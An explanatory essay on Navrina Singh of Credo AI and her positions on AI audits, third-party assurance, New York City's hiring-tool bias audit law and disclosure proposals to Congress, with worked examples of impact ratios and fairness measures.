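# Navrina Singh on AI audits, third-party assurance and transparency reporting

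## Navrina Singh, Credo AI and what an AI audit is

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, an American company that sells software for AI governance, meaning the rules, reviews and records an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or buys. Banks, employers and hospitals use AI systems to rank and score people, who usually have no way to tell whether a system works or treats them fairly. One way to find out is an audit, in which somebody examines the system against stated criteria and reports a finding. Lawmakers who want audits have to decide who may conduct them, by whose rules, on what evidence, and how much of the result to make public. Singh has given her views on these questions to New York City, the US House and the US Senate.

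She came to the subject from industry. After a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, she spent more than a decade at the mobile chip designer Qualcomm, then moved to Microsoft to work on software and cloud computing. She began thinking about responsible AI at Microsoft, according to Kumar (2026), in *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association’s 2026 Luminary Award*. The OECD's biography, *Navrina Singh*, lists several product and business leadership roles across the two companies. Singh (2022), in *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, said Credo AI was founded in March 2020, and the company's *About us* still lists her as chief executive.

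It is unclear whether Singh still holds her best-known public post, a seat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The Commerce Department appointed her in April 2022 as one of the committee's first 27 members, who advise the President, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Kumar counted the seat among her current roles in August 2026. But members serve three-year terms, with a second at the secretary's discretion, so Singh would have needed a reappointment in 2025. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, and the agency offers the list of current members only by email. The IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals, refers to her seats on the boards of the Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla AI in the past tense in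 its biography, *Navrina Singh*.

### What Credo AI sells

In a hypothetical case, a software firm builds a model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay. A bank buys the model, declines anyone who scores below 60, and pays for Credo AI's platform.

The bank first registers the system as what Credo AI calls an AI use case, a product or project that may contain several models and runs in a particular region and industry. Scoring personal loans is one use case. If the bank later uses the same model to set credit card limits, that is a separate use case with its own file.

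Next the bank attaches requirements, which come in Policy Packs. In each pack, Credo AI translates a law, a standard or a company's own policy into a checklist of technical and process requirements, and adds a report template. The company describes the packs in *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*, an OECD catalogue entry that the OECD has not vetted. For the loan model, a rule against discrimination might become an instruction to compare approval rates for men and women and attach the result.

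Credo AI's customers then gather evidence by assigning questions and controls (specific safeguards or checks) to named colleagues, who answer them or upload test results. According to Credo AI's *Create Artifacts for Audit*, the software tracks which documents each use case still lacks and logs every decision to create a paper trail. Finally, the platform fills in the report template for an internal committee, a regulator, an outside auditor or a customer. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a reinsurer that managed this whole process in Excel before it bought the software.

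More recent versions continue after launch. Credo AI's current product page, *Measurable Trust for Every AI System*, advertises monitoring of live systems and of AI agents, which are programs that take actions on their own. In September 2026, Credo AI added an outside standard for such agents.

The bank's own staff decide what to register, and they supply or connect most of the evidence, so the result is a well-organised self-assessment. An independent auditor may use the file later and will probably work faster because of it, but the numbers in it could still be wrong.

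Credo AI earns money when organisations must document and assess their AI. Laws of the kind Singh has asked for would enlarge its market, and a duty to keep assessing AI suits a software subscription better than a single inspection would. That is a good reason to test her arguments against evidence from people who do not sell governance software, but not to dismiss them. Credo AI sees a good deal of how assessment goes in practice, since its customers range from the largest corporations to small firms, according to Singh (2023) in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*.

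### Assessment, audit, assurance and certification

People in this field use four words loosely, and some of the disagreements about policy are partly disagreements about the words.

Assessment is the broadest term, covering any structured evaluation of an AI system, by its maker or by someone else. For example, the software firm makes an assessment when it runs its loan model on last year's applications and counts how many high scorers later defaulted.

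An audit needs stated criteria and a finding. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, defines an audit as an evaluation of performance, process or both against transparent criteria. Suppose the criterion for the loan model is that approval rates for men and women with similar incomes and repayment histories may differ by no more than three percentage points. If the auditor finds rates of 58% for men and 51% for women, the model fails, and anyone with the criterion and the figures can see why.

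Whether an audit must also be independent is less settled. NTIA acknowledges that organisations can audit themselves but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. In Credo AI's glossary, the *Audit* entry describes an independent inspection, while the *Auditing or Audibility of AI Systems* entry allows the organisation that built or deployed a system to audit it internally. So a bank that announces it has "audited" its loan model may mean that an outside firm examined it or that its own staff did.

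Classifying auditors as first, second or third parties removes some of that ambiguity. The software firm is a first party when it tests its own model. A second party has dealings with the firm, such as the bank that checks the model before buying it or a consultant under contract to the firm. A third party, in the strict sense, neither builds nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. Looser definitions are common. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so the bank's internal audit department might well qualify. Outsiders have less of a conflict of interest than insiders, but often less access to the data and code.

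Assurance is the wider work of giving other people justified confidence in a system. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides it into measuring how a system functions, evaluating the results against benchmarks, and communicating them. The term comes from accountancy, and Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University draw on that field to distinguish assurance from audit. An auditor checks whether a company's financial statements are accurate, while an assurance provider also looks at how the company produces them, by observing the organisation, collecting feedback from employees and inspecting quality controls.

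Carried over to AI, this gives them three contrasts:

- An audit looks at what the system does, while assurance also looks at how people built it and run it.
- An audit mostly comes after deployment, while assurance goes on from the first proposal to the monitoring of the live system.
- An audit looks for failures to comply, while assurance tries to help the organisation repair them.

In the loan model example, the auditor arrives in March and reports the seven-point gap. The previous summer, the assurance provider asked why the firm wanted to use applicants' postcodes and whether loan officers could overrule a score.

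The first of these contrasts is the weakest. NTIA includes process in its definition of an audit, Credo AI's auditing entry covers how a system was built, and Kim and colleagues concede that earlier researchers have used "audit" for much of what they themselves call "assurance", a word they chose partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The contrast in timing is more useful, because when an assessment happens affects what the assessor can still prevent.

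Their evidence that assurance works is preliminary. They built a set of interview questions, a matrix of responsibilities, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried these on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. In the trials, they found problems specific to each system. They treat the claim that a good process causes good outcomes as a widely accepted premise and did not try to demonstrate it. Until someone does, an assurance provider who finds the bank's procedures in order still has to measure the approval gap.

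An assessor who has spent a year advising a bank on its model is then judging work that is partly their own. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, cannot accredit firms that offer "assurance as a service", and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives conflict of interest as the reason.

Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. Accreditation is a check, by a body such as UKAS, that the certifiers are competent and impartial. The standard matters as much as the certifier; as the department puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The standard also determines what the certificate covers. If the bank obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, customers would know that it has a proper system for managing its AI, but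 a declined applicant would not know from the certificate whether the loan model is accurate.

### What the documents let a reader check

This work produces what Credo AI calls governance artifacts, which are structured records of how an organisation designs, assesses and monitors an AI system. The company's *Governance Artifact* entry lists records such as model cards, dataset cards, impact assessments, audit reports and transparency reports. Transparency reports are regular disclosures of how a system behaves and how its owner governs it.

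The model card is older than Credo AI. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in a paper they presented in January 2019. They wanted every trained model to come with a short document stating the model's intended uses and its test results, both overall and for different groups of people. The year before, Gebru and others had suggested a similar document for training data, based on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Credo AI's dataset cards follow that approach.

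For the loan model, four of these documents would look roughly like this.

| Document | What it contains | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's purpose and version, test results overall and by group, known limits | Whether the firm meant the model for lending, and whether it reported results for women and men separately | Whether the results are true, or hold for this bank's applicants |
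| Dataset card | Where the past loan records came from, the years they cover, gaps and limits | Whether the data are recent and include people like the bank's applicants | Whether the records are accurate, or the firm trained on exactly these data |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Whom the scores affect, what a wrongful refusal costs them, effects on equality and privacy, planned safeguards | Whether the bank thought about a particular group or risk before launch | Whether the forecast came true and the safeguards work |
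| Audit report | The auditor, the criteria, the data and period tested, the method and the finding | Whether the criteria make sense and the finding follows from the figures | Anything outside the audit's scope, and how the model behaves after later changes |

The first two documents, model cards and dataset cards, describe parts of an AI system. Credo AI's *Model Card* entry explains that developers can write a model card before anyone has decided what the model is for, so even an excellent card cannot settle whether a bank should use the model. Credo AI treats both cards as components of an impact assessment, which also covers the system's actual use. An impact assessment is still mostly a forecast by an interested party. Only the audit report can give the reader a judgement from outside the organisation, and only if the auditor is independent.

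A document also has to reach its reader. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, separates documentation from transparency because an organisation can keep complete records and show them to nobody, and what it publishes may leave out relevant details found in its internal files (CDT, 2024). The bank could hold all four documents and release only the model card, and the applicant with a score of 59 would learn very little from it.

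### Singh's two premises

Singh consistently argues that an AI system has to be assessed throughout its life, and that the right measures depend on what the system is for.

Credo AI says auditing is "not a one-time event" and that governance artifacts have to change whenever the model, the data or the use changes. In the loan example, interest rates rise, a different set of people apply, and the software firm ships an update, so by autumn the finding from March describes a system the bank no longer runs. The British government and the Carnegie Mellon researchers also want assessment across the lifecycle.

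It does make independence harder to arrange, because an outside auditor seldom sits in a bank all year. The bank's own staff and monitoring software will do most of the daily monitoring, and outside auditors will come in at intervals. They will then need to examine the monitoring as well as the model.

The second premise is as easy to accept as the first and nearly as hard to apply. A loan model that wrongly refuses people does a different harm from a fraud detector that lets thefts through, so a single pass mark for both would mean little. Credo AI gives the example of a model in European health care, which needs different controls from one in American finance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology similarly lets low-risk uses rely on fewer assurance techniques than high-risk ones. But if measures vary with the use, somebody has to choose them each time, and the choice can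 decide the result. The loan model fails on approval rates, but it might have passed if the bank had asked the auditor to check only how well its scores predict repayment.

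## Who may audit under New York City's hiring law

In December 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

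The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and writes the detailed rules. It published drafts in September and December 2022 and the final version in April 2023. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* narrows that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore doesn't cover a CV score that a recruiter weighs equally with an interview. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination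 laws still apply.

### Singh's letter and the final rules

Singh wrote to the department on 6 June 2022, three months before the first draft. The letter, which she signed for Credo AI (2022), welcomed the law and made seven points, mostly about gaps in its text. Several of those gaps were later closed, but in its final notice the department credits its changes to comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups in general, so nobody can trace a particular change to Singh.

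Her first point was that the law required a test for disparate impact but didn't otherwise define "bias" or "audit". Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Under the final rules, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

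Singh's second point was that an auditor who decides the rules of an audit and then applies them has a conflict of interest. She wanted somebody outside both the vendor and the employer to write the rules. The department did much of what she wanted by prescribing the calculations, but it left the remaining rules to the market. The *Harver SSP Public Summary*, an audit summary for a hiring tool, uses criteria written specifically for Local Law 144 and holds the audited company responsible for ensuring that its own bias tests meet them.

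Singh asked, but did not answer, whether an audit by the company's own staff would count and whether a Big Four accounting firm would have to separate its advisory work from its auditing.

The department's September draft allowed in-house auditors who had not helped to develop or use the tool, but its December draft excluded all in-house auditors. At the hearing in January 2023, Jason Albert of the payroll company ADP asked the department to restore the earlier version, arguing that insiders understand the systems best and that there were still few outside auditors. Ryan Carrier of the non-profit ForHumanity wanted the department to go further and adopt the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's definition of independence (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *DCWP Rules Hearing*, 2023). The final rules kept the ban. The city's slides for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit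 Industry*, state that a business using or developing a tool cannot audit it.

Singh's other question is still open. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection disqualifies auditors who have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, who work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who have a significant financial interest in either. It doesn't mention advice, so a firm that advised a vendor on compliance could apparently audit that vendor later, if it was still capable of "objective and impartial judgment". Carrier's proposal would have dealt with this, since Sarbanes-Oxley bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

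The final rules gave Singh less on her remaining requests. She wanted audits to cover disability, age and sexual orientation, and pointed out that the council had dropped some groups between its first bill and the final law. The rules require only sex, race and ethnicity. She also argued that an auditor needs the model, the demographic data and the outcomes, which may belong to different companies, since the vendor has the model and the employer has the applicants' records. The rules don't give auditors a right to see the model. They require auditors to use data from real hiring where enough exists, and otherwise allow test data with an explanation.

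Singh also wanted employers and vendors to keep detailed results and to publish a summary that would help candidates understand how a tool works and for whom it works better. Under the rules, the summary must give the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios for each group, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use. This tells applicants for whom the tool works better, but not how it arrives at a score. Singh later made a broader case to Congress for mandatory disclosure.

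### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Singh's sharpest criticism was that an audit might be nothing more than a check against the four-fifths rule, which she said would "add no value" to the protection of candidates. Under this old federal rule of thumb, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The rule was never the legal standard for discrimination, and the federal government may be abandoning the idea behind it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo from June arguing that disparate impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination.

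The city requires the ratio but not the 0.8 threshold, so the mandatory part of an audit covers even less than the audit Singh complained about. But "no value" is an overstatement, because a published ratio of 0.5 for a large group would help applicants and lawyers decide where to investigate.

The ratio is least reliable for small groups. In the department's sample table, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789, just under the 0.8 threshold. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

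It also leaves out everyone whose group is unknown. Suppose an employer's tool selects 100 of 500 men (20%) and 85 of 500 women (17%). The impact ratio for women is 17 divided by 20, or 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. Whether the tool would still pass if they were counted depends on their sex.

| The 200 undeclared applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
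|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 20% | 17% | 0.85 |
| All women | 20% | 13.6% | 0.68 |
| Half women, half men, with 5 selected from each | 17.5% | 15% | 0.86 |
| All men | 15.7% | 17% | 1.00 |

The employer would have to publish that 200 people were missing from the calculation, but not how many of them the tool selected.

### Credo AI's work for AdeptID

*Local Law No. 144* (Doria, 2023), a post on Credo AI's website, describes the company's work under the law with AdeptID, which makes software that matches people to jobs. One of AdeptID's tools picks out promising candidates for apprenticeship-based training, and Credo AI's policy team first concluded that the law applied to it. The two companies then created a custom Policy Pack, a type of Credo AI checklist, that combined the legal requirements with AdeptID's own measures of bias. AdeptID's data scientists tested the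 tool with Credo AI's open-source software and generated a report on the platform. Credo AI's staff then reviewed the report and recommended ways to reduce bias and improve compliance.

The company says this took two months, but its sources differ on what AdeptID had achieved by then. Credo AI's *Beyond Compliance* claims "100% governance to LL-144 Policy Pack", three times faster and cheaper than with consultants. The OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024) says that an unnamed start-up, whose details match AdeptID's, complied fully with the law. The policy pack is a checklist that Credo AI helped to write, and completing it is a smaller achievement than complying with the law. The final rules did not yet exist when Doria's post appeared in February 2023. A later version of the case study is titled *How (And Why) AdeptID Achieved EU AI Act Compliance for Talent Matching*, but its text is still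 mostly about New York.

The OECD entry describes the limits of the data more openly. AdeptID had self-reported demographic data, which many companies lack. But some people leave such questions blank because they value their privacy or fear discrimination, and others misread the question or give the answer they think looks best. Software cannot fix these gaps and errors, so the 200 undeclared applicants in the invented example would be a problem for any auditor, however good the checklist.

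Credo AI was probably not the independent auditor that the law requires. Doria calls Credo AI's part a "third-party review" of AdeptID's own assessment and never calls it the statutory audit. No published audit of AdeptID's tool seems to name an auditor.

AdeptID ran the tests itself, but that doesn't settle the matter. When the audit firm BABL AI examined a tool from the hiring software company Eightfold, it also gave an opinion on bias tests that the company had presented. But in its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), BABL AI declares itself an independent auditor under the law, says its fee has no bearing on its decision, and formally states its opinion. Doria reports no such declarations or formal opinion for AdeptID.

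Singh's question about the Big Four also applies to her own company. Credo AI advised AdeptID on whether the law applied, helped to write the criteria, supplied the software and then reviewed the report. If it had also signed the statutory audit, it would have been judging work against criteria it had helped to write, which is close to the conflict she described in 2022. Her remedy would not have prevented that conflict, because she asked only that the rules come from outside the vendor and the employer, and Credo AI is outside both.

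The best reply is that Credo AI was preparing a client for an audit, as a bookkeeper prepares accounts for an auditor. The city set the core requirements, AdeptID's extra measures added to them, and somebody had to interpret a law that Singh had already called unclear. I find this convincing in AdeptID's case if a separate auditor came afterwards.

 

It is weaker for the business as a whole. Credo AI's *AI Governance AI audit & assessment* page lists audits, assessments and preparation for Local Law 144 together. SHRM's *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*, from the association of human resources managers, names Credo AI as the auditor of another hiring platform, SeekOut. If Credo AI also advised SeekOut, the bookkeeper comparison would fail in that case. Other firms also combine software and auditing. Holistic AI runs what it calls independent, impartial audits on its own platform, according to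 its case study, *Holistic AI*.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, a paper presented in June 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The city kept no public register, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, though they probably missed some. They copied the figures into a single dataset and checked the entries by hand.

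In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit that compares a dozen small groups can easily produce one low ratio by chance, so this does not mean half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

Several other findings support Singh's letter. The impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. So auditors were still setting some of the rules themselves, even for a formula the city had written. Nearly all auditors tested only the groups the law names, which left out disability and age, as Singh had warned.

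She was also right to worry about data. About 75% of the reports used data from real hiring and 16% used test data, while the researchers could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people. Even real data could mislead, because employers may pool their records and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. The median is also a poor stand-in for real practice, because an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could shut out a group whose members score above the median as often as others do.

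The summaries were often of little use to a candidate. The researchers could not find the job in question for 62% of the audits, and for 86% they could not find when the employer first used the tool, a date the rules require. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

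Singh did not foresee how much demographic data would be missing. She asked for auditors to have access to it, which implied that someone already had it. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the others.

Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this mattered by assuming, for each group in turn, that all the missing applicants belonged to it. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*), if the tool selected none of the missing people, and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), if it selected all of them. For women in the invented example, the limits are 85/700 and 285/700, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 2.04.

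By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That is probably the fairer estimate, although people who fear discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank.

### Who published nothing, and who checked

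The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98% use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. As a result, when an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

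Singh's letter did not raise this problem, but she wrote it before the department drafted its narrow definition. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, raised it at the January 2023 hearing. He said most tools are meant to assist recruiters, so employers could claim exemption by calling the score one factor among many. A year later, Ben Fichter, co-founder of the audit firm ConductorAI, reported that many employers were making this claim, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Both men sell audits and would gain from a broader law, but the very small number of published audits fits their account.

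In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

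The potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and accounted for a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers with published audits. Even among these employers, the department missed most of the potential problems.

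When Singh wrote in 2022, the department had asked for comments on a schedule of penalties, but she didn't discuss penalties or how the city would find employers that ignored the law. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025, and the Comptroller's staff found enforcement rare. A better definition of an independent auditor does little for applicants if employers can skip the audit without penalty.

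The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

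WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. More staff will help it handle complaints. But rejected applicants can complain only if they know that a tool screened them, and the employers most likely to have told them are the ones already following the law.

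## Why Singh asked Congress to require disclosure

On 29 September 2022, less than four months after her letter to New York, Singh told the House Subcommittee on Research and Technology that companies should have to disclose how they buy, build and use AI. She wanted regular reports on AI across all industries, whereas New York had asked for one kind of figure about one kind of tool. Agreed standards for a good system barely existed yet, and she expected the reports to lead to them.

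### From reports to standards

In her written testimony, Singh reasons roughly as follows:

1. Companies keep their test results private because they cannot tell whether the results are good or bad, or how they compare with those of competitors.
2. If the law makes every company report, outsiders can compare the results.
3. The comparison shows what good systems achieve, which provides benchmarks.
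4. Regulators can turn the benchmarks into standards and enforce them.

The lender in the earlier example doesn't know whether the seven-point gap between its approval rates for men and women is unusual. If only this lender publishes its gap, newspapers may attack it while a rival with a twelve-point gap keeps quiet. If the law makes twenty lenders report, everyone can see how seven points compares. If most of the gaps are below three points, a regulator could reasonably make three the limit.

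Singh bases her claim that companies stay silent out of uncertainty on what she hears from Credo AI's customers, and she gives no figures. Companies may also stay silent because they know their results are bad, or because their lawyers fear that a rejected applicant will use the results in court. Mandatory reporting would cover these companies too, but they would have a strong incentive to choose metrics that make their results look good.

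Reports are comparable only if companies measure the same thing in the same way. New York's auditors did not always do this, even though the city gave them a formula. Yet Singh wanted assessors to choose from a wide variety of metrics to suit each use, and wanted the company building a system to have a say in which performance metrics were acceptable. One lender might then report its approval rates while another reported how often it wrongly predicted a default, and nobody could use the two reports to rank the models, even if both were honest.

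Even comparable reports show only what companies achieve now. If the twenty lenders' gaps range from seven to fifteen points, the best lender's model still favours men by seven points. More reports will not settle how large a gap the law should allow, so somebody has to decide that.

### Fairness in a loan and in a cancer scan

Singh resisted a single measure because she distinguished parity of outcomes, where a system gives a benefit to different groups at similar rates, from parity of performance, where it works equally well for each group.

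Singh wanted parity of outcomes for a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. She would call the model unfair if it rated Black women creditworthy much less often than white men. She also described a system that gave a wife a far lower credit limit than her husband, although they shared an address and a household income. She wanted parity of performance for a system that looks for tumours in scans. Such a system could diagnose breast cancer far more often in women than in men and still be fair, provided that it was equally accurate for both.

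A hypothetical example shows how far the two can differ. A hospital scans 10,000 people in each of two groups, and the system finds 90% of the cancers in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with cancer | 200 | 100 |
| Cancers found | 180 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the group correctly flagged | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The system performs equally well for both groups but produces unequal outcomes, because it correctly flags twice as many people in group A. New York's impact ratio would be 0.5. To equalise the outcomes, the hospital could flag only 90 people in group A, but it would then miss 110 cancers there instead of 20. Or it could flag another 90 people in group B, of whom at most ten would have cancer.

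The use also determines which errors matter most. For cancer detection, Singh would compare false negatives across groups, because telling a sick person they are healthy can kill them. For face recognition that unlocks a phone, she would focus more on false positives, which let strangers unlock it.

The loan example is less settled than Singh makes it sound. A bank could argue that lending resembles the cancer scan, because an accurate model will approve fewer people from a group where fewer can repay. A civil rights lawyer could reply that incomes and credit records reflect past discrimination. Both understand the context but disagree about what a lender owes its applicants.

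At the hearing, Jake LaTurner, a Republican from Kansas, asked Singh how Congress could write meaningful rules when she wanted benchmarks for fairness but had also said that no single metric could fit every industry. Singh replied that standards could be specific to their context, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). She cited the work of NIST, the federal standards agency, and said transparency reporting would help with benchmarking. When LaTurner asked what Congress could do better, she suggested starting with metrics and reporting requirements tailored to each context.

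Congress could have one benchmark for personal loans and another for tumour detection, just as cars and toasters have different safety tests. But Singh's answer is incomplete, because she didn't say who would draw the boundaries between uses or choose the measures for each. If the categories are too narrow, there is little to compare. A benchmark for personal loans might draw on hundreds of lenders, while one for loans to first-time farmers in Kansas might have only three to draw on.

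A regulator would therefore have to decide what lenders must measure before it could learn from their reports what a good result looks like. Singh came close to saying this later in the hearing. She told Randy Feenstra, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that government should develop standards that mandate disclosures, which would then encourage benchmarking. If she meant that government should standardise the reports before it sets standards for the systems, her argument is much stronger. New York's law, despite its faults, began to standardise reports for hiring tools.

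### The Chamber of Commerce's case for waiting

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, told the same hearing that prescriptive regulation was "premature" (*Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, 2022). He wanted the Federal Trade Commission to hold off on general rules for algorithms until Congress had acted and NIST had finished its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide planned for January 2023. He argued that existing laws cover many decisions that companies make with AI, and that fear of liability already makes companies careful. He also wanted rules to differ by sector, and Singh largely agreed.

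Crenshaw's most concrete example was self-driving cars. More than two dozen developers had submitted voluntary safety assessments to the federal road safety agency, and he said these gave the public significant transparency while leaving developers flexible. But the example also illustrates Singh's worry, because a developer that doesn't want to be compared can submit nothing.

Crenshaw told the subcommittee that voluntary guidelines are enforceable to some extent, since agencies can act against a company that falsely claims to follow them. But a company can avoid that risk by making no claim. Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, described a similar problem in security. He said researchers had developed ways to protect the data inside AI systems, but companies had deployed little of this work, largely for lack of incentives.

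Singh rejected the idea that regulation would drive companies abroad or make AI stagnate, again citing conversations with companies. Crenshaw's concern about timing is harder to dismiss, because a premature standard could write the wrong measure into law. But it is a much weaker objection to compulsory reporting, because Crenshaw wanted agencies to build a strong public record before they wrote prescriptive rules, and company reports would be a good way to do that.

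### What Singh added in 2023

Singh returned to the subject in November 2023, in a statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum on transparency. By then generative AI had become a main concern, and Singh asked for disclosures along the supply chain, from the makers of large general models such as GPT-4 to the companies that build applications on them. If the lender's software supplier uses GPT-4 to read applicants' bank statements and OpenAI changes the model, the lender may not find out unless OpenAI and the supplier disclose the change.

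Singh asked senators to imagine a "report card" for every AI system, covering its performance, robustness, fairness and risks. She offered Credo AI's own AI Trust Reports as one way to provide this information. They describe the risks of a particular use of AI, the controls on that use and the company's compliance. She said the reports would help start-ups market themselves. That is a legitimate purpose, but it gives companies a reason to leave out bad news.

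Singh also wanted Congress to make companies disclose the percentage of their investment that goes into AI safety and governance. Companies could easily publish that figure, but it would be hard to interpret. A company that spends $200 million of its $1 billion investment on safety would report 20%, and so would a start-up that spends $2 million of $10 million. If the larger company bought another $1 billion of chips the next year and kept its safety budget the same, it would report 10%, although its safety work hadn't shrunk. The percentage also depends on what counts as safety. Training a chatbot not to insult customers might qualify, even though the company would have paid for that anyway. Dollar amounts and a fixed definition would help, but they wouldn't show what the money achieved.

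Singh also proposed "AI assurance sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies could test their systems and get feedback from regulators. Companies would have a "grace period" to comply with new rules without immediate penalties. She argued that early mistakes are inevitable in such a young field and that honest efforts deserve some protection. This would help small firms in particular, which she said should not have to adopt standards as fast as multinationals.

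Singh did not say whether a system in a sandbox could be making decisions about real people. The grace period harms nobody if the lender tests its model on old applications, but if the model is live for six months and wrongly rejects 300 people, they have lost their loans whether or not the regulator forgives the lender. A good result could also mislead buyers, because the lender's next applicants may differ from the ones in the test, and "tested in a government sandbox" would look like official approval on a website. Regulators could prevent most of these problems by excluding live decisions from the grace period and publishing all the results, including the bad ones.

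Finally, Singh proposed an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI. Her 2022 testimony had relied heavily on NIST, which has no power to compel anyone, but either of these could enforce her plan.

### Disclosure without compulsory audits

Singh did not ask Congress to make independent audits compulsory in either of her written statements, her oral testimony or her answers to the subcommittee. She did say in 2022 that AI systems should be auditable. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed Crenshaw's and the NIST witness's answers to later written questions, but none from Singh.

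Singh was not opposed to compulsory audits, since she had welcomed New York's law. She may have thought standards had to come first, because an auditor needs criteria. But if nobody checks the report cards, a lender with a seven-point gap can report a gap of only three points.

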